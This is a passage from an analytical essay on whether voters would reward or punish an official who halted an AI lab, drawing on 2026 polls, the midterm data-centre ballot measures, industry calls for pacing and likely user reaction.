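Job losses are probably a stronger argument for a halt with voters than loss of control. In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* also found that voters leaned towards economic disruption as the greater worry. But these questions present AI as the threat to jobs. The halted company would say that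 the halt itself was eliminating jobs and raising prices for its customers, and the polls don't show how many people would believe it.

### A majority that few people vote on

People can support a policy, and even call it urgent, without basing their vote on it. In a May Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Yet in Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% of 1,004 likely voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country, while 29% named the cost of living. In a September poll by the New York Times and Siena University, less than 1% named AI or data centres as the issue that would matter most to their vote in November, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026).

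When midterm voters had to pick one issue from a list, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second. Voters seem to give AI more weight in exit polls that let them call any number of issues "major". Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in the CBS News (2026) exit poll, about nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and a similar share said it of the cost of living.

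A small group that cares strongly about a halt can outweigh a majority that cares less. Suppose that in a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 64,000 favour halting a lab, but only one in 200 of them would change their vote because of it. The official who orders the halt gains 320 votes. If 20,000 oppose the halt and one in 40 of them would change their vote, perhaps because they work for the lab or own its shares, the official loses 500. The result is a net loss of 180 votes, even though supporters of the halt outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

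Gun control is the usual American example of a popular policy failing in Congress. In April 2013, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, although polls showed that about nine in ten Americans supported such checks. Opponents were more likely than supporters to base their vote on the issue, and they had a well-organised lobby.

Quiet majorities still have some influence. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators also worry about what inattentive voters would think if a challenger told them about a decision. These voters have the most influence when they can trace a harm they notice to something the legislator did. Under this theory, an official who let a lab continue would be politically safe until a serious accident, and might then face a severe voter backlash. The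 official therefore has little reason to act on the majority's view before an accident happens.

### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A widely repeated figure of 33 out of 45 came from an incomplete count the next morning. Other totals range from 44 to 50, partly because some include votes held earlier in the year. All the trackers agree on the single exception, Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

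These places are not typical of the country. Twenty-one of the restrictive measures were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), and measures like these tend to appear where opponents have already organised. Many are also fairly mild. Some apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts or last just 180 days. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the article's own count of at least six outright bans.

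People's reasons for opposing data centres have little to do with dangerous models. Ohioans complained about electricity bills, noise, water and secretive planning, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In the September poll by the Times and Siena, 61% of 1,503 likely voters opposed building data centres for AI. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 32% of these opponents cited water or the environment, 21% local communities and resources, and 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI. Angela Huffman of the farming group Farm Action, a campaigner in Ohio, said she did not oppose AI at all.

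Opposition to data centres still partly reflects attitudes to AI. Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) show that people who think AI does more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre. A politician could perhaps use anger about electricity bills to build support for restraining the labs. But voters who blocked a data centre to keep their bills down would have no obvious reason to support a training halt at a lab in San Francisco.

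The votes also do little to slow AI immediately. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead mostly as planned. National Law Review suggests that limits on new sites could make existing ones more valuable, which would help companies that have already secured computing capacity.

However, voters opposed to data centres have punished officials for being too friendly to the industry. In Piqua, Ohio, the city commission approved a Meta data centre in November 2025. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that a year later voters banned data centres from the city and recalled three commissioners, including the mayor. Those three would probably have been better off politically if they had rejected Meta's project.

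Governors noticed the anger before the election. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused grid approvals for data centres. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) describes this as a freeze on several pending projects until an audit, and adds that New York governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on new facilities. Hochul also negotiated the ban on releasing dangerous models out of the RAISE Act. She may have been stricter about data centres than about models because voters see the costs of data centres on their electricity bills, whereas a dangerous model may not have harmed anyone yet.

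Despite his pause, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium on data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Both winners were Democrats in a year when Trump's approval was about 38%, so they might have won without the issue.

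The Senate race in Michigan was closer to a vote on AI itself. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won, had called for a "total pause" in AI development. But his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also wanted strict regulation, so neither candidate favoured leaving the labs largely unregulated. El-Sayed's victory shows that a candidate who supports a pause can win a competitive state, which should reassure some politicians even if the pause won him no votes.

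### Calls from inside the industry

An official who orders a halt can expect the industry to call the order ignorant. That charge is harder to make if the industry has itself asked for restraint. On 12 September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Employees had also argued for slower development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

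These calls seem to have given legislators some political protection. Infobae reports that Rogers, an ally of Trump, broke with him that same weekend and wrote that the time to stop a crisis "was yesterday". Senator Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, also planned to appear at a conference on regulation with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

They gave administration officials much less. Trump replied on 14 September that the only control the country needed was a president with a high IQ. After that, a cabinet secretary who cited Amodei in support of a halt would have been siding with a company executive against the president.

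The executives had not offered to accept a halt order either. Anthropic disputed the one it received in June, and other labs might do the same. The executives' calls would therefore give more political protection to an official who imposed the same limits on every lab than to one who stopped a single company.

An executive's support for a halt would not persuade many voters directly, since only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup (2026). It would probably do more to reassure investors and members of Congress who fear that a halt would wreck the industry. The public may find employees' warnings easier to believe, because employees have less to gain than executives from rules that hinder a rival.

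### Would users resent a halt?

People who dislike AI in general can still value the service they use. In the October poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Pew's February survey found that about half of adults use AI chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT. If an official withdrew ChatGPT, more than four in ten adults would lose a service they had used and would know whom to blame, even though some of them may well have told a pollster that AI was moving too fast.

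The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June is a poor test of this resentment, because few people had had time to depend on them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, some while the models were offline and others after they returned. But the survey covered attitudes to AI in general, and any change since the centre's previous survey, in February and March, could have many causes.

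The Chinese users who protested when ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew their AI companions are more informative, because they had used the companions long enough to miss them. Their complaints about lost chat histories also suggest that officials could reduce the anger with an easy step, letting people download their data before a deployment halt takes effect, if it is safe to wait a few days.
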